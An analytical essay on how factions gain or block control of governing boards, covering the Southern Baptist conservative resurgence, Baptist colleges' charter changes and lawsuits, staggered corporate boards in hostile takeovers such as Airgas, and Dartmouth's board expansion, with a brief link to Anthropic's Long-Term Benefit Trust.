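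The Convention was also changing what it expected of its teachers. At the 1985 meeting it had set up a Peace Committee, with members from both sides, to investigate the conflict. In its final report, which messengers adopted overwhelmingly in June 1987, the committee said most Southern Baptists believed that Adam and Eve were real people and that the Bible's miracles had happened. It asked seminaries to hire people who reflected these views. The AAUP noted that the committee also urged the two sides to live in harmony, but trustees could enforce the hiring advice more easily.

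Other institutions changed too. In 1990 messengers cut funding by 87% for the Baptist Joint Committee on Public Affairs, which favoured strict separation of church and state. Christianity Today reported that the cut mainly benefited the Christian Life Commission, which conservatives supported. In March 1994 trustees of Southwestern Seminary in Texas dismissed its president, Russell Dilday. After messengers elected Patterson president of the Convention in 1998, Christianity Today's *Patterson’s Election Seals Conservative Control* (1998) called the appointment strategy "wildly successful".

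In 1980 Patterson told Druin that the aim was never to get anyone fired and that he would not favour changing the Convention's 1963 statement of faith. The Convention adopted a new statement in 2000. Patterson may have been sincere, but an organiser's assurances could not bind future trustees.

The new statement limits who can become a trustee and who can vote for one. The current bylaws of the Southern Baptist Convention require every trustee to affirm it, and the constitution requires churches that send voting messengers to have a faith and practice that closely matches it. Changing the statement takes a two-thirds vote at two annual meetings in a row, so the conservative majorities are much harder to replace than the moderate ones were.

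### Why the checks and the moderates failed

The Convention had several rules that might have stopped a faction from filling the boards. One limited presidents to two years in a row, but it applied only to individuals, so the conservatives elected another of their candidates whenever a president's time ran out. Rogers came back in 1986 for two more years.

The committees had to include people from every state, and under today's bylaws half the members of the Committee on Nominations must be laypeople. These rules spread the seats across regions and occupations but don't protect a minority view, because a president can find allies in every state. The Convention had no equivalent of the party limits on US regulatory commissions. Chapman won 58% of the vote in 1990 and promised to appoint people who believed in "the perfect word of God". Presidents who kept such promises could turn 58% of the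 vote into nearly all the new seats.

In principle, messengers could reject the committees' choices. Under the current bylaws, the Committee on Nominations must publish its list 45 days before the annual meeting, and messengers can amend it. But each messenger may propose only one person at a time, so replacing a majority of a 68-member committee would take 35 successful amendments during a two-day meeting that also has other business. Each amendment also needs a majority of the messengers present, and a faction that can bring enough messengers to elect a president can usually defeat amendments.

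The president also chairs the meeting. In 1985 Stanley ruled an alternative slate for the Committee on Boards out of order, and a Southern Baptist named Robert Crowder sued. Federal courts declined to settle what they saw as an internal church dispute. Patterson recounts that Stanley, while facing the lawsuit, hired a professional parliamentarian, Barry McCarty, for the 1986 meeting. Patterson considers McCarty essential to any account of the conservative victory.

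Moderates eventually copied the conservatives' methods. One group, Baptists Committed to the Southern Baptist Convention, put most of its effort into turning out messengers for the 1990 election. Winning that election alone would have achieved little. A moderate president elected in June 1990 would not have influenced any trustee elections until June 1992, and because seminary seats opened once a decade, moderates would have had to win six annual elections in a row to appoint a majority. Conservatives had faced the same delays, but they had started 11 years earlier, in 1979, and apparently had more voters. Christianity Today reported that after the moderates' defeat Stan Hastey, one of their leaders, conceded that conservatives might outnumber them.

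Attempts at compromise also helped the conservatives. In October 1986 the presidents of all six seminaries issued the Glorieta Statement, which called the Bible "God-breathed" and promised balance in the classroom. At Southeastern, Lolley followed it with a plan to monitor fairness in teaching. The plan angered some professors because it implied that they had been unfair, and it did not satisfy the most militant trustees. The trustee who had questioned Barnes then cited the Glorieta Statement to justify doing so. When the Peace Committee's report came out, conservative leaders were disappointed and considered opposing it. They sent people to listen in on the moderates' coffee gatherings, learned that the moderates hated the report, and let it pass.

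The moderates' remaining option was to leave. Many joined a new association, the Cooperative Baptist Fellowship, although Ross (2004), in *25 years later, passions still strong on Southern Baptists’ conservative takeover*, noted that some churches belonged to both the Fellowship and the Convention. The Baptist colleges had another option because state conventions controlled them, and several later changed who chose their trustees.

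### Recovery or takeover?

Conservatives believed that members were recovering institutions they owned. Patterson told Druin that B. H. Carroll, Southwestern's first president, had advised his successor on what to do if liberalism appeared in the seminary. He should take the matter first to the faculty, then to the trustees, then to the Convention and finally to the people, because "the people will always hear you". On this view, winning the presidency was an appeal to the owners after their employees had refused to listen. Southern Seminary in Kentucky had also set a precedent in 1879, when it parted with a professor, Crawford Toy, after he accepted Darwin's theory and doubted the traditional authorship of several biblical books.

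Patterson estimates that in 1979 only about 20 of more than 200 seminary professors were conservative. He was a participant in the events, and his count depends on what he meant by conservative. Patterson (2012), in *Theological Drift*, also cites a 1976 master's thesis on students at Southern Seminary. Among first-year students, 89% believed in life after death, compared with only 42% of final-year students. Similarly, 87% of first-year students had no doubts about the divinity of Jesus, compared with 63% of third-year students. These figures compare different groups of students at one seminary, so we cannot conclude from them that its teaching changed anyone's mind, though they might still have alarmed Baptist parents.

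The sociologist Nancy Ammerman, a moderate, gave the conservative case better support in *Baptist Battles*, her study of the conflict. Patterson (1991), in *Special Books Section*, reviewed the book with evident delight. According to his summary, Ammerman found that the agencies' staffs and trustees were overwhelmingly moderate by 1978, although most Southern Baptists were conservative, and that established leaders had kept conservative pastors out of positions of influence in the 1950s and 1960s. If so, moderates had already been using appointments to preserve their own control.

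Patterson was not a neutral reviewer, and he rejected Ammerman's main thesis that the dispute grew out of cultural differences. One set of figures in the review is also hard to interpret, because it puts 88% of Southern Baptists in various fundamentalist or conservative groups and 17% in moderate ones, a total of 105%. But Patterson later wrote that Ammerman had sent the magazine a letter confirming that the review was accurate.

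Moderates saw a faction taking over a denomination that had room for both sides. Vestal said the 1990 election was about whether the Convention would remain "united" and "inclusive", not about who believed the Bible. Moderates appealed to older Baptist principles, especially the priesthood of all believers, which they took to mean that Baptists should tolerate different readings of scripture. Southeastern's Articles of Faith required professors to accept the authority of the Bible but also said that God had left the conscience free from human doctrines. In a 1987 speech defending that freedom, Lolley warned against letting majority opinion determine truth, reminding the seminary that "our Lord was crucified with the majority agreeing".

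The moderates also objected to how the conservatives used their power. Vestal called the pressure on seminary and agency staff "theological McCarthyism". The AAUP reported that many people regarded inerrancy as a code word for a wider political programme, including opposition to abortion and to women in the ministry. Messengers who voted for a president because they trusted the Bible did not necessarily support that whole programme.

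The founding rules support the conservatives on who should control the boards. Trustees were supposed to answer to the Convention, and the current bylaws say they should represent its members "rather than the staff of the entity", so a president elected by messengers had a strong claim to influence who sat on the boards. The moderates have a better case against what some trustees then did, such as judging professors by a doctrinal test that the seminary had not adopted. The elections also gave conservatives no clear mandate to exclude the large minority that voted against them.

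Whether conservatives took over a seminary or restored it depends on the seminary. Patterson rejects the word "takeover" in general but concedes that "the moderates had a point" about Southeastern and Midwestern, because both had been to the left of most Southern Baptists since they opened. The Convention still owned these two seminaries and could change their direction, but doing so was a new policy because neither had a conservative past to restore.

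Some of the winners had mixed feelings about the fight. Patterson told *Christianity Today* in 1998 that the methods may not have been the wisest, though he still considered the battle essential. He later wrote that he regretted the suffering of moderates and their families. Albert Mohler, the conservative president of Southern Seminary, wrote in *The Southern Baptist Reformation* that the Convention had changed at "an incredibly high cost".

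### The Conservative Baptist Network and the 2026 election

Around 2020 some conservatives began arguing that the Convention was drifting left again, particularly on race and social justice. They formed the Conservative Baptist Network and tried to win the presidency, hoping to use the same chain of appointments. Two candidates aligned with these critics, Mike Stone and Tom Ascol, lost, according to Religion News Service's *Willy Rice, Florida pastor and abuse crisis skeptic, elected SBC president* (2026).

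The critics finally won in June 2026, when Willy Rice, a Florida pastor, beat Josh Powell of South Carolina by 5,217 votes to 3,821, almost the same percentage margin as in 1990. The Network shared the victory with a separate group, the Center for Baptist Leadership, which was among Rice's most prominent supporters and whose director called the result a vindication. The Baptist Record put attendance at 11,692 messengers, about a quarter of the 1985 total, so a well-organised faction now needs far fewer people to win.

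Rice wants the Convention to have another renewal like the one in the 1980s and 1990s. He also knows the appointment process, since he has chaired both the Committee on Committees and the Committee on Nominations, as Christ Over All's *Josh Powell and Willy Rice* (2026) points out. But the candidates differed much less this time. Both opposed women pastors and said people had exaggerated the Convention's sexual abuse crisis. They disagreed mainly about whether the institutions needed reform and how far to trust the people leading them.

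In 2025 Rice had tried a more direct route, leading an effort to abolish the Convention's public-policy arm, the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission. AP (2026) reports that messengers voted the proposal down, but that the commission's president resigned soon afterwards. Approval would not have been final, because the bylaws require majorities at two successive annual meetings to close an institution.

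Rice's election has not yet changed any trustee seats. His first Committee on Committees will meet in June 2027, and the resulting trustee nominees will face a vote in June 2028. If he wins a second year, his appointees will influence two rounds of trustee elections, covering about a fifth of seminary seats and a quarter of seats on boards with four-year terms. To fill a majority of a seminary's seats this way, Rice and like-minded successors would have to win every presidential election through 2031. They could gain control sooner if enough sitting trustees already agree with them.

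## Baptist colleges that changed who chose their trustees, 1986 to the 2010s

The conservatives who won the Southern Baptist presidency after 1979 gained influence over six seminaries but not over most Baptist colleges, because state conventions with their own annual meetings elected the colleges' trustees. Conservatives could try to win those conventions, and then the colleges' boards, in the same way. Several colleges avoided this by rewriting their charters while their boards still had moderate majorities.

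### Baylor's 1990 charter

Baylor University in Waco, Texas, had about 12,000 students and was the largest Baptist university in the world. The Baptist General Convention of Texas and its predecessors had elected Baylor's trustees for more than a century, and many Baptists thought this put them in charge. According to an 1870 report to convention members, they "virtually control" Baylor because they could dismiss any trustees who disobeyed them. But the university's 1845 charter gave no convention legal control over it, as Strand notes in *Baylor University and the Baptist General Convention of Texas*.

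The difference rarely mattered while the two sides got along. In the 1920s, the Texas convention suspected Baylor of teaching evolution and set up a commission on textbooks, but it still made Baylor's president the chairman. He told students that the commission would only give advice, and the commission soon disappeared from the records.

By 1990 Baylor's president, Herbert Reynolds, feared that conservatives would win control of the Texas convention and then replace the trustees. On 21 September that year, the trustees voted to give the university a new governing body. According to an Associated Press report in The Battalion (1990), a student newspaper, the convention had elected all 48 trustees, but under the new charter a board of 24 regents would run Baylor. The trustees would appoint six regents and the sitting regents would elect the other 18, making three quarters of the new board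 self-perpetuating.

*How to steal a university*, an unsigned article from about 1991, describes how Reynolds arranged the vote. University lawyers drafted the charter, and it went onto the trustees' agenda as "miscellaneous business". Reynolds cut the power to the fax machines in the administration building in case conservatives tried to get a restraining order. After the vote, staff turned the machines back on and faxed the charter to the Texas secretary of state. Bill Grubbs, a conservative trustee, called it "a beautiful job". These details come from a single article, but nobody disputes that the trustees approved the charter without asking the convention.

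Baylor's trustees could change the charter by themselves, so Baylor had to act before conservatives gained a majority on the board. A conservative majority could have blocked the change or written a charter that suited it. But because Baylor acted before a takeover, it could never show that one would have happened. The unsigned article says that fundamentalists already dominated the Texas convention, but the Los Angeles Times' *Debate Over Control of Baylor University Divides Texas Baptists*, published just before the convention's November 1991 meeting, describes them as still trying to win control of it.

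Conservatives saw the new charter as a way to avoid losing elections. Joel Gregory, a former president of the Texas convention, expected the convention to explore every legal means of reversing the vote. David Sweet, a pastor, wrote that if the trustees refused "to take the risks that democracy entails", they should ask whether they were truly Baptists.

### What the Texas convention kept

In 1991 the two sides agreed that Baylor's regents would elect 75% of the board and the convention's messengers 25%, and that every regent would be Baptist. According to Baptist News Global's *BGCT approves renegotiated agreement with Baylor University* (2011), the convention also recognised Baylor in the agreement as an independent "nonmember corporation" that could amend its charter or bylaws without anyone else's consent. The convention thereby accepted that Baylor could take away its quarter of the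 seats.

Baylor used this freedom in February 2011, when the regents voted to let Christians who were not Baptists hold up to a quarter of the board's seats. A task force of the Texas convention expressed "profound and deep disappointment" and pointed to a clause requiring both parties to sign any amendment to the agreement, according to Baptist News Global's *BGCT Executive Board calls for renegotiated agreement with Baylor* (2011). But the task force conceded that the same agreement let Baylor change its bylaws, so Baylor could change the arrangement the agreement described without amending its text.

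A new agreement that October weakened the convention further. A convention committee had previously named four of the five people who nominated the convention's regents. Under the agreement, Baylor's president and the chair of its regents would name three of the five, and Baylor could refuse to seat an elected regent for good cause. Nominees for regent still needed approval from a convention committee and the annual meeting. Messengers accepted the agreement with few dissenting votes.

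Under Baylor University's current bylaws, the convention's right to elect regents is a "delegation of authority" that Baylor can change on its own. If one of the convention's regents leaves early, the remaining regents can choose the replacement. Baylor's graduates, who elect three regents, have better protection. Those three can be removed by the board only for cause and can demand arbitration, and only graduates can fill their seats. A 2016 legal settlement with the alumni association also limits Baylor's power to change this arrangement.

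The convention could still use its funding to bargain with Baylor. It withheld funding after the 1990 vote, according to the unsigned article, but later resumed it. Baptist Standard's *Baylor regents vote to allow non-Baptists on board* reports that the convention gave Baylor more than $26 million between 2000 and 2009. In September 2011 the convention's executive board recommended cutting the annual amount from $2.8 million to $1.9 million. Baptist News Global's *BGCT moves forward with funding cut, new agreement with Baylor* (2011) explains that payments based on enrolment would now go only to colleges where the convention elected at least 75% of the trustees. Baylor had gained the most from those payments because it had the largest enrolment of the Texas Baptist schools.

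### Wake Forest, Furman and later departures

Wake Forest University in North Carolina broke away in 1986, four years before Baylor. Furman University in South Carolina also made its board self-perpetuating. *How to steal a university* describes both as having severed ties with their state conventions, whereas Baylor kept a formal relationship, some convention funding and a minority of convention-elected regents. Severing ties removes the need to keep renegotiating, but it also ends the convention's remaining influence and much of its reason to fund the college.

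Texas Baptists Committed (1994), a group that campaigned for the moderates, reported that Samford University in Alabama and Mississippi College had also just made their boards self-perpetuating, as Stetson University in Florida had done earlier. Samford and Mississippi College wanted to stay close to their conventions. The group called the changes sad but necessary, and pointed to the dismissal at Southwestern Seminary that March.

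### The Missouri lawsuits

In 2000 and 2001 the boards of five Missouri Baptist Convention agencies also changed their charters so that they could choose their own members. The agencies were Missouri Baptist University (then a college), a retirement home called The Baptist Home, the Missouri Baptist Foundation, the Windermere conference centre and the newspaper Word & Way. The Pathway, the convention's newspaper, later put their combined assets at more than $240 million.

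The convention sued in August 2002. Its lawyers called the charter changes the "non-profit equivalent of a hostile take-over", according to The Pathway. The agencies' defenders thought conservatives had taken over the convention. Missouri Baptist University said that a group called Project 1000 had recruited messengers to elect conservatives, and that conservatives had then changed the nominating procedures to put their allies on agency boards.

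The courts decided the cases on the wording of the charters:

| Agency | Did its charter require the convention's consent to amendments? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Windermere | No | Agency won in 2008 and on appeal in 2009 |
| Word & Way | Apparently not; its wording resembled Windermere's | Convention dropped the case in 2010 |
| Missouri Baptist Foundation | Yes | Convention won; appeals ended in 2016 |
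| Missouri Baptist University | Yes | Convention won in 2017 and on appeal in 2019 |
| The Baptist Home | Yes | Convention won in 2017 and on appeal in 2019 |

Windermere was part of the convention until August 2000, when the convention made it a separate corporation and gave it substantial assets. Windermere's charter let the convention elect the trustees. Messengers approved the charter that October, after the convention printed it in the meeting's daily bulletin. Nine months later, the trustees removed the convention's right to elect them.

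In *The Executive Board of the Missouri Baptist Convention v. Robin Carnahan* (2008), the Circuit Court of Cole County explained that Missouri law had offered the convention two ways to stop Windermere's trustees from changing how the board was chosen. The convention could have made itself a legal member of the corporation, because a nonprofit with members needs their vote to change how it selects its board. Or it could have added a clause requiring its consent to amendments. Windermere's charter had no consent clause and stated that the corporation "shall have no members". The judge called that choice inexplicable and thought the trustees had acted in a "seemingly ungrateful spirit", but ruled for them.

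The convention argued on appeal that it was a member whatever the charter said, because state law defined a member as someone with a continuing right to elect trustees. The appeals court disagreed. In a Baptist Press report by The Pathway's staff, the convention's lawyer, Michael Whitehead, objected that judges could not let the person who drafted a charter override a definition in a statute. He also pointed out that the law allowed consent clauses but did not require them. The convention also claimed that its former executive director, who filed the charter and became a member of Windermere's board, had deliberately left out the consent clause. Even if he did, the messengers had approved the charter without it.

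The other charters were older and stricter. The university's charter made amendments "subject to the approval of the Missouri Baptist Convention", a right the convention had held since 1964. The Baptist Home's 1960 charter required a two-thirds vote of the trustees and the convention's approval for amendments. Neither board obtained that approval, and in *The Executive Board of the Missouri Baptist Convention v. Missouri Baptist University* (2019), the Missouri Court of Appeals ruled unanimously against both.

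The consent clause also gave the convention standing, meaning the right to bring a case. Missouri law usually allows only the attorney general, a director or a member to challenge a nonprofit's power to act. The convention had lacked standing against Windermere, but it had standing against the university and the home because the clauses gave it rights that the boards could not remove alone.

The Baptist Home replied that state law in 1960 had not allowed outsiders to veto amendments. It warned that a body that could veto amendments, appoint trustees and lay claim to the assets would in effect own the charity. The judges answered that the statute set only minimum standards, to which founders could add stricter ones. Otherwise, they reasoned, rules requiring a supermajority of the board would also be invalid. The judges also doubted that lawmakers had meant to stop benefactors from protecting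 charities against "rogue board members".

The judges did not decide whether conservatives had captured the convention. Some of the university's arguments concerned creationism and Noah's ark, and American courts avoid ruling on religious doctrine. The judges also found the university's written defences too confusing to consider. A similar complaint in a secular organisation might get a fuller hearing.

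### When a board can rewrite its own appointment rules

Baylor and the Missouri agencies acted for much the same reason, and their charters explain the different legal results better than each side's moral claim does. Baylor's founders had never given a convention legal control, so its trustees could fairly argue that they were protecting an independent university. The Baptist Home's charter made it "subject to" the convention, which gave its trustees a much weaker claim to independence. The convention arguably had its best moral claim against Windermere, which it had created and endowed less than a year before the trustees broke away, but that was the case it lost.

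A board that can amend its own appointment rules can escape a faction that has captured its appointing authority, but it can also escape a legitimate authority whose members have chosen leaders the board dislikes. Requiring the authority's consent to amendments prevents both. The requirement therefore helps most when the board is more likely to go astray than the authority, and it does harm when a faction has captured the authority. The people drafting a charter have to guess which danger is greater, often decades in advance. Anyone assessing Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust needs to ask the same question about whose consent its amendments require.

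A consent clause may also take many years to enforce. The Baptist Home refused to seat the convention's trustees from 2000, and the university's board ran the university under its new charter from 2001. The appeals court did not rule against them until February 2019. Under the university's old rules, trustees could serve three consecutive three-year terms before taking a break, so the entire board could have changed in that time. The Biblical Recorder reported that the Foundation, which had $150 million in assets, kept its independent board until its final appeal failed in September 2016.

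By the time a court rules, the assets may be gone. Windermere's board defaulted on a loan of more than $20 million in 2003 and handed 941 of the centre's original 1,300 acres to a lender, according to the Baptist Press report. The convention kept suing over the land after it lost the case over the board. The Pathway's *Windermere Case Closed* (2014) reported that the Missouri Supreme Court ended the litigation over the land in May 2014 with a one-sentence order.

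## Staggered company boards in takeover fights, 1980s to 2011

In a hostile takeover, a bidder tries to buy a company against its board's wishes. Both sides accept that shareholders elect the directors, unlike Missouri Baptists and their agencies, who fought over who had the right to appoint trustees. The takeover dispute is over how quickly shareholders can replace the directors. During the takeover wave of the 1980s, many US companies adopted staggered boards, usually with three classes of directors serving three-year terms that end in different years. By 1998, 58% of large US public companies had one.

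### Why a bidder has to win twice

A bidder would rather buy a majority of the shares and deal with the directors later, but a poison pill prevents this. Once any single holder passes a set stake, often 15%, the pill lets the other shareholders buy new stock at a discount, which makes crossing that threshold prohibitively expensive. The board can cancel the pill at any time. Delaware's Supreme Court approved the pill in 1985, and the state's courts have since let boards keep one in place against bids the directors consider too low. A bidder that cannot persuade the directors therefore has to replace them.

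On a nine-member board with three classes, the bidder's candidates can win three seats at one annual meeting and three more at the next, for a total of six. Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian (2002), in *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards*, calculated how long a bidder with the shareholders' full support would wait for a majority under different rules:

| Election rule | Shortest wait | Longest wait | Average wait |
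|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders can replace the board at any time | None | None | None |
| Whole board elected every year | None | 1 year | 6 months |
| Three classes, one elected each year | 1 year | 2 years | 18 months |
| Whole board elected every three years (not allowed in Delaware) | None | 3 years | 18 months |

Electing the whole board every three years and staggering the elections produce the same average wait for a bidder, but staggering protects directors better. If the whole board is elected at once, a bidder that appears just before an election can win control almost immediately. Against a staggered board, it always has to wait at least a year, and many bidders will buy something else instead.

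Having to win two elections also makes it riskier for a bidder to set a price. Shareholders are reluctant to vote for a bidder's candidates without a firm offer, so the bidder has to name a price before the first election and stand by it until the second. Suppose a company is worth $100 a share today and will be worth either $130 or $70 in a year, with equal probability. It is always worth 20% more to the bidder, which offers $110. Shareholders will refuse the offer if the value rises to $130. They will accept if it falls to $70, so the bidder gets the company only when it has to pay $110 for something worth $84 to it. If there were a single election a year from now, the bidder could wait to see what the company was worth before making an offer.

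This protection disappears if shareholders can dismiss directors without cause or pack the board. It is also weaker if the classes are created in the bylaws, which shareholders can usually change alone, than in the charter, which can't be changed without the board's approval. Bebchuk and colleagues therefore call a staggered board "effective" only if the charter establishes it, shareholders need cause to remove directors, and they cannot pack the board.

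Directors can also try to pack the board. In a 1988 Delaware case, an outside shareholder wanted to enlarge a seven-member board to 15 and fill the eight new seats. The directors quickly added two seats and filled them, but the court struck down the addition because it interfered with the shareholders' right to elect a new majority.

### What happened in 92 hostile bids

To test their argument, Bebchuk and colleagues collected all 92 hostile bids for US companies that began and ended between 1996 and 2000. They read each target's charter and bylaws and found that 45 targets had effective staggered boards. Another 11 had staggered boards that a bidder could get around, and the remaining 36 had none.

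| Outcome | Effective staggered board (45 targets) | All others (47 targets) |
|---|---|---|
| Still independent after 9 months | 60% | 34% |
| Sold to the first bidder within 9 months | 16% | 32% |
| Sold to another buyer within 9 months | 24% | 34% |
| Still independent after 30 months | 47% | 23% |

Adjusting for the size and price of the bid and the bidder's tactics hardly changed the difference. An effective staggered board raised the average target's estimated chance of staying independent for nine months from 34% to 61%. Staggered boards that bidders could get around had no detectable effect, but there were only 11 such cases, too few to rule out a small one.

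No bidder in the sample took over an effective staggered board by winning two elections, and only one, U.S. Surgical, got as far as a first vote. In August 1996, it offered $18 a share for Circon, a medical device company, almost 70% above the market price. U.S. Surgical could not easily pack the board, because changing the relevant bylaw required the votes of two thirds of all shares. Insiders held about a quarter, so U.S. Surgical would have needed 89% of the rest.

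U.S. Surgical waited instead, and won two seats on Circon's board in October 1997. Circon's chief executive, Richard Auhll, had assured employees that even if this happened, "little actually changes". Charles Elson, one of the new directors, later described the pair as "surrounded" at the board table. In June 1998, a few months before the second election, U.S. Surgical sold itself to Tyco, which had a policy against hostile bids. Circon's board then sold the company to another buyer for 17% less than U.S. Surgical's original offer. By contrast, when IBM bid for the software company Lotus in June 1995, Lotus's shareholders could replace all six directors at any time, and Lotus agreed to a deal in less than a week.

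Bebchuk and colleagues also estimated that effective staggered boards cost the shareholders of these targets 8–10% of their value. Sale prices were about the same with or without such a board, but companies that stayed independent did worse than those that sold. This estimate is less certain than the figures on control. In one regression the loss was about eight percentage points with a standard error of ten, so it could easily be chance. Critics could also accept the main result and draw a different lesson. In a reply titled *Takeover defenses work. Is that such a bad thing?*, Gordon asked whether anyone should be shocked that defences do what companies adopt them to do.

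### Air Products' bid for Airgas

In October 2009 the industrial gas company Air Products privately offered $60 a share for Airgas, which sells gas in cylinders. Airgas refused, and in February 2010 Air Products made a cash offer directly to shareholders. Airgas had nine directors in three classes and a poison pill with a 15% ownership limit. Its charter allowed shareholders to remove directors without cause, but only with 67% of all voting shares.

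Air Products nominated three candidates for Airgas's board at the 2010 annual meeting. According to Chandler (2011), the trial judge in *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc.*, it told shareholders that the three were independent and would consider its offer "without any bias". It also proposed a bylaw to hold all future annual meetings in January, so that the second election would come four months after the first instead of about a year. Airgas's directors changed the bylaws so that they could delay the 2010 meeting and have more time to make their case to shareholders and demonstrate the company's performance.

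On 15 September, shareholders elected all three candidates and approved the January bylaw. Airgas's founder and chief executive, Peter McCausland, was among the directors who lost their seats. Eight days later, the board created a tenth seat and put McCausland in it.

The bylaw had won 51.8% of the votes cast, but only 45.8% of the shares entitled to vote. Delaware's Court of Chancery upheld it in October, and the state Supreme Court unanimously reversed in November. The charter said that directors served until the annual meeting "in the third year following the year of their election", but did not say outright that a term lasted three years. A meeting in January 2011 arguably fitted that description for directors elected in 2008.

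In *Airgas, Inc. v. Air Products and Chemicals, Inc.*, the Delaware Supreme Court (Ridgely, 2010) called the wording on directors' terms ambiguous and looked at how other companies understood it. Among Fortune 500 companies incorporated in Delaware, 58 used similar wording for their staggered boards, and 46 of them told shareholders that directors served three-year terms. Air Products itself used this wording and described its directors' terms that way. The court concluded that cutting eight months from a term amounted to removing directors without cause, which required a vote of 67% of the shares.

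Air Products still had three nominees on the Airgas board. *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc.*, a summary by Potter Anderson, the law firm that represented Airgas, reports that they insisted on hiring a third independent financial adviser. In December Air Products raised its offer to $70 and called it final. The whole board rejected it, including the three nominees, one of whom told the others, "We have to protect the pill." The board maintained that Airgas was worth at least $78.

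Air Products asked the Court of Chancery to make Airgas cancel the pill. In February 2011 Chandler refused, which ended the fight. He had "a hard time believing" that a low price alone threatened shareholders, who he thought already had all the information they needed, but he felt bound by the Supreme Court's earlier decisions. To continue, Air Products would have had to wait for another election, which was not expected before September, according to Akin Gump's *Delaware Court Upholds Airgas Board's Use of Poison Pill* (2011).

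### When nominees disagree with their sponsor

Air Products had won three of the six seats it needed, but none of the three new directors supported its $70 offer. They could not have forced the other seven directors to accept it, so they could have supported it as a favour to Air Products without changing the result. Their refusal suggests that they really thought the price was too low. They may also have absorbed their seven colleagues' views, although their demand for another adviser is some evidence against this.

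Their view of the price was at least plausible. Airgas shares had reached $71.28 in November, when the offer was still $65.50, though hopes of a higher bid probably explain part of that share price.

Air Products had nominated the three directors, but Airgas's shareholders had elected them, and they owed legal duties to Airgas and its shareholders. Air Products had also promised voters independent candidates, presumably because candidates openly loyal to Air Products would have been less likely to win. The Southern Baptist presidents did not face this problem because their supporters wanted trustees committed to inerrancy.

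Other bidders' nominees behaved differently. Elson's remark about being surrounded suggests that Circon's two new directors remained outsiders on its board. At a smaller company, HEI, Fant Industries won four seats in August 1998, replaced the chief executive and completed its takeover. Nominees can evidently serve the bidder that chose them, and the studies of chief executives and co-opted directors suggest that loyalty to a sponsor is common. But predicting capture from seat counts also requires knowing how the sponsor selected its candidates, whom they legally serve, and what they will learn on the board.

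### Why large companies returned to annual elections

In 2005, 49% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, gave directors three-year terms. Spencer Stuart's *2025 US Board Index* (2025) shows that this share fell to 8% by 2015 and was 11% in 2025. Nearly all the other companies elect every director annually.

Investors began to turn against staggered boards around 1990, when court decisions made the poison pill much stronger. Many shareholders had approved staggered boards before then without knowing how well they would protect directors. Among the companies that one research service covered, managers' proposals for new staggered boards fell from 88 in 1986 to 10 in 2000, because shareholders had stopped voting for them. Shareholders also proposed ending existing ones. BlackRock, Vanguard and other large investors came to favour annual elections for all directors,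 as did the two leading firms that advise investors on how to vote.

Research on company value encouraged this shift. Bebchuk and Cohen found that companies with staggered boards in their charters were worth less, and argued that the boards were at least partly responsible. But struggling companies may also be more likely to adopt them. To separate the two explanations, Cremers, Litov and Sepe tracked companies from 1978 to 2011 in *Staggered Boards and Firm Value, Revisited* (2013). They found that companies became more valuable after adopting a staggered board and less valuable after dropping one.

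Their published version, *Staggered boards and long-term firm value, revisited* (2017), makes a narrower claim. It reports no evidence that staggered boards reduce firm value in general, and links them to higher value at companies that innovate or depend heavily on relationships with stakeholders, such as employees and suppliers. A supplier may hesitate to build a factory for one customer if a new owner could cancel the arrangement next year, and staggered terms make the customer's long-term promises more believable. Cremers and Sepe (2016) therefore asked investors' advisers to end their blanket opposition to staggered boards.

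*Staggered Boards and the Wealth of Shareholders*, by Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang, used the two Airgas rulings on the January bylaw to test whether staggered boards reduce the value of other companies. The first ruling weakened staggered boards, and the second restored their strength a few weeks later. Share prices at the companies most exposed to the rulings rose after the first and fell after the second, as one would expect if investors thought staggered boards reduced value. This is better evidence of causation than a comparison of different companies, but it records only investors' immediate judgement of two events.

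*Settling the Staggered Board Debate* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) describes the two camps of scholars and argues that both left out important factors. After correcting for these, it found that adopting a staggered board had no statistically significant effect on company value. The evidence that staggering keeps directors in control is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it raises or lowers company value.

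During the 1990s, staggered boards became more common among companies going public and less common among large established ones. In samples that Bebchuk and colleagues cite, 34% of companies going public had staggered boards in 1991–92, and 82% did in 1999. Founders and early investors can write a staggered board into a company's rules before public shareholders have a vote, and Anthropic has likewise provided for one in the future.

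Directors often serve for years even with annual elections, because shareholders usually re-elect them. The average tenure on S&P 500 boards was 7.8 years in 2025. Companies that switched to annual elections gave up protection in the rare year when someone seriously contests the election. Their shareholders can now replace a failing board at a single meeting, which is what most investors want. At a company whose directors must also protect a public mission, the same power would let shareholders who cared only about profit replace the whole board in one day. A staggered board with three classes would require them to win votes at two meetings about a year apart to take control, but it would also delay the removal of directors who had abandoned the mission themselves.

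## University boards, 2004 to 2026

University boards can change hands more easily than company boards. A governor or the board itself often fills a university board's seats, whereas a hostile bidder has to win shareholders' votes before it can replace a company's directors. In 2007 Dartmouth College's board added eight seats and filled them itself, and in 2023 a governor appointed almost half the board of New College of Florida in one day. Virginia's Senate tried to stop a governor who had filled every board seat on schedule. Hungary's government gave the trustees it chose seats for life.

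### Dartmouth adds eight seats

Dartmouth, a private university in New Hampshire, had 18 trustees before September 2007. Alumni chose eight, and the board chose another eight, known as charter trustees. The college's president and the state's governor held the other two seats automatically. *College Board set apart from peers* (The Dartmouth, 2010) traces the equal split to an 1891 agreement between the college and its alumni. According to the college, charter and alumni trustees normally serve at most two four-year terms.

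Dartmouth's Alumni Council nominated candidates for the alumni seats, but others could get onto the ballot by petition. T. J. Rodgers, Peter Robinson and Todd Zywicki won seats this way in 2004 and 2005, and Stephen Smith followed in 2007 (The Dartmouth, *Board of Trustees sees structural shift over time*, 2012). Petition candidates then held half the alumni seats.

On 8 September 2007 the board voted to add eight seats, all for charter trustees. The alumni kept their eight seats, but their share of the board fell from 44% to 31%, while the charter trustees' share rose from 44% to 62%.

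The board's chairman, Charles Haldeman, said recent elections had been so divisive that more of them would not be good for Dartmouth (Fain, 2007, *Dartmouth Expands Board, Reducing Role of Alumni Elections*). The college's alumni magazine pointed out that the 31% alumni share was still one of the highest among 30 comparable institutions, and that petition candidates could still run. Critics thought the change violated the college's charter and weakened ordinary alumni (The New York Sun, *Dartmouth Guts Power of Competitively Elected Trustees*). Many alumni had also been proud of the equal split, which was unusual among universities (Jaschik, 2007, *Dartmouth Approves Controversial Board Changes*).

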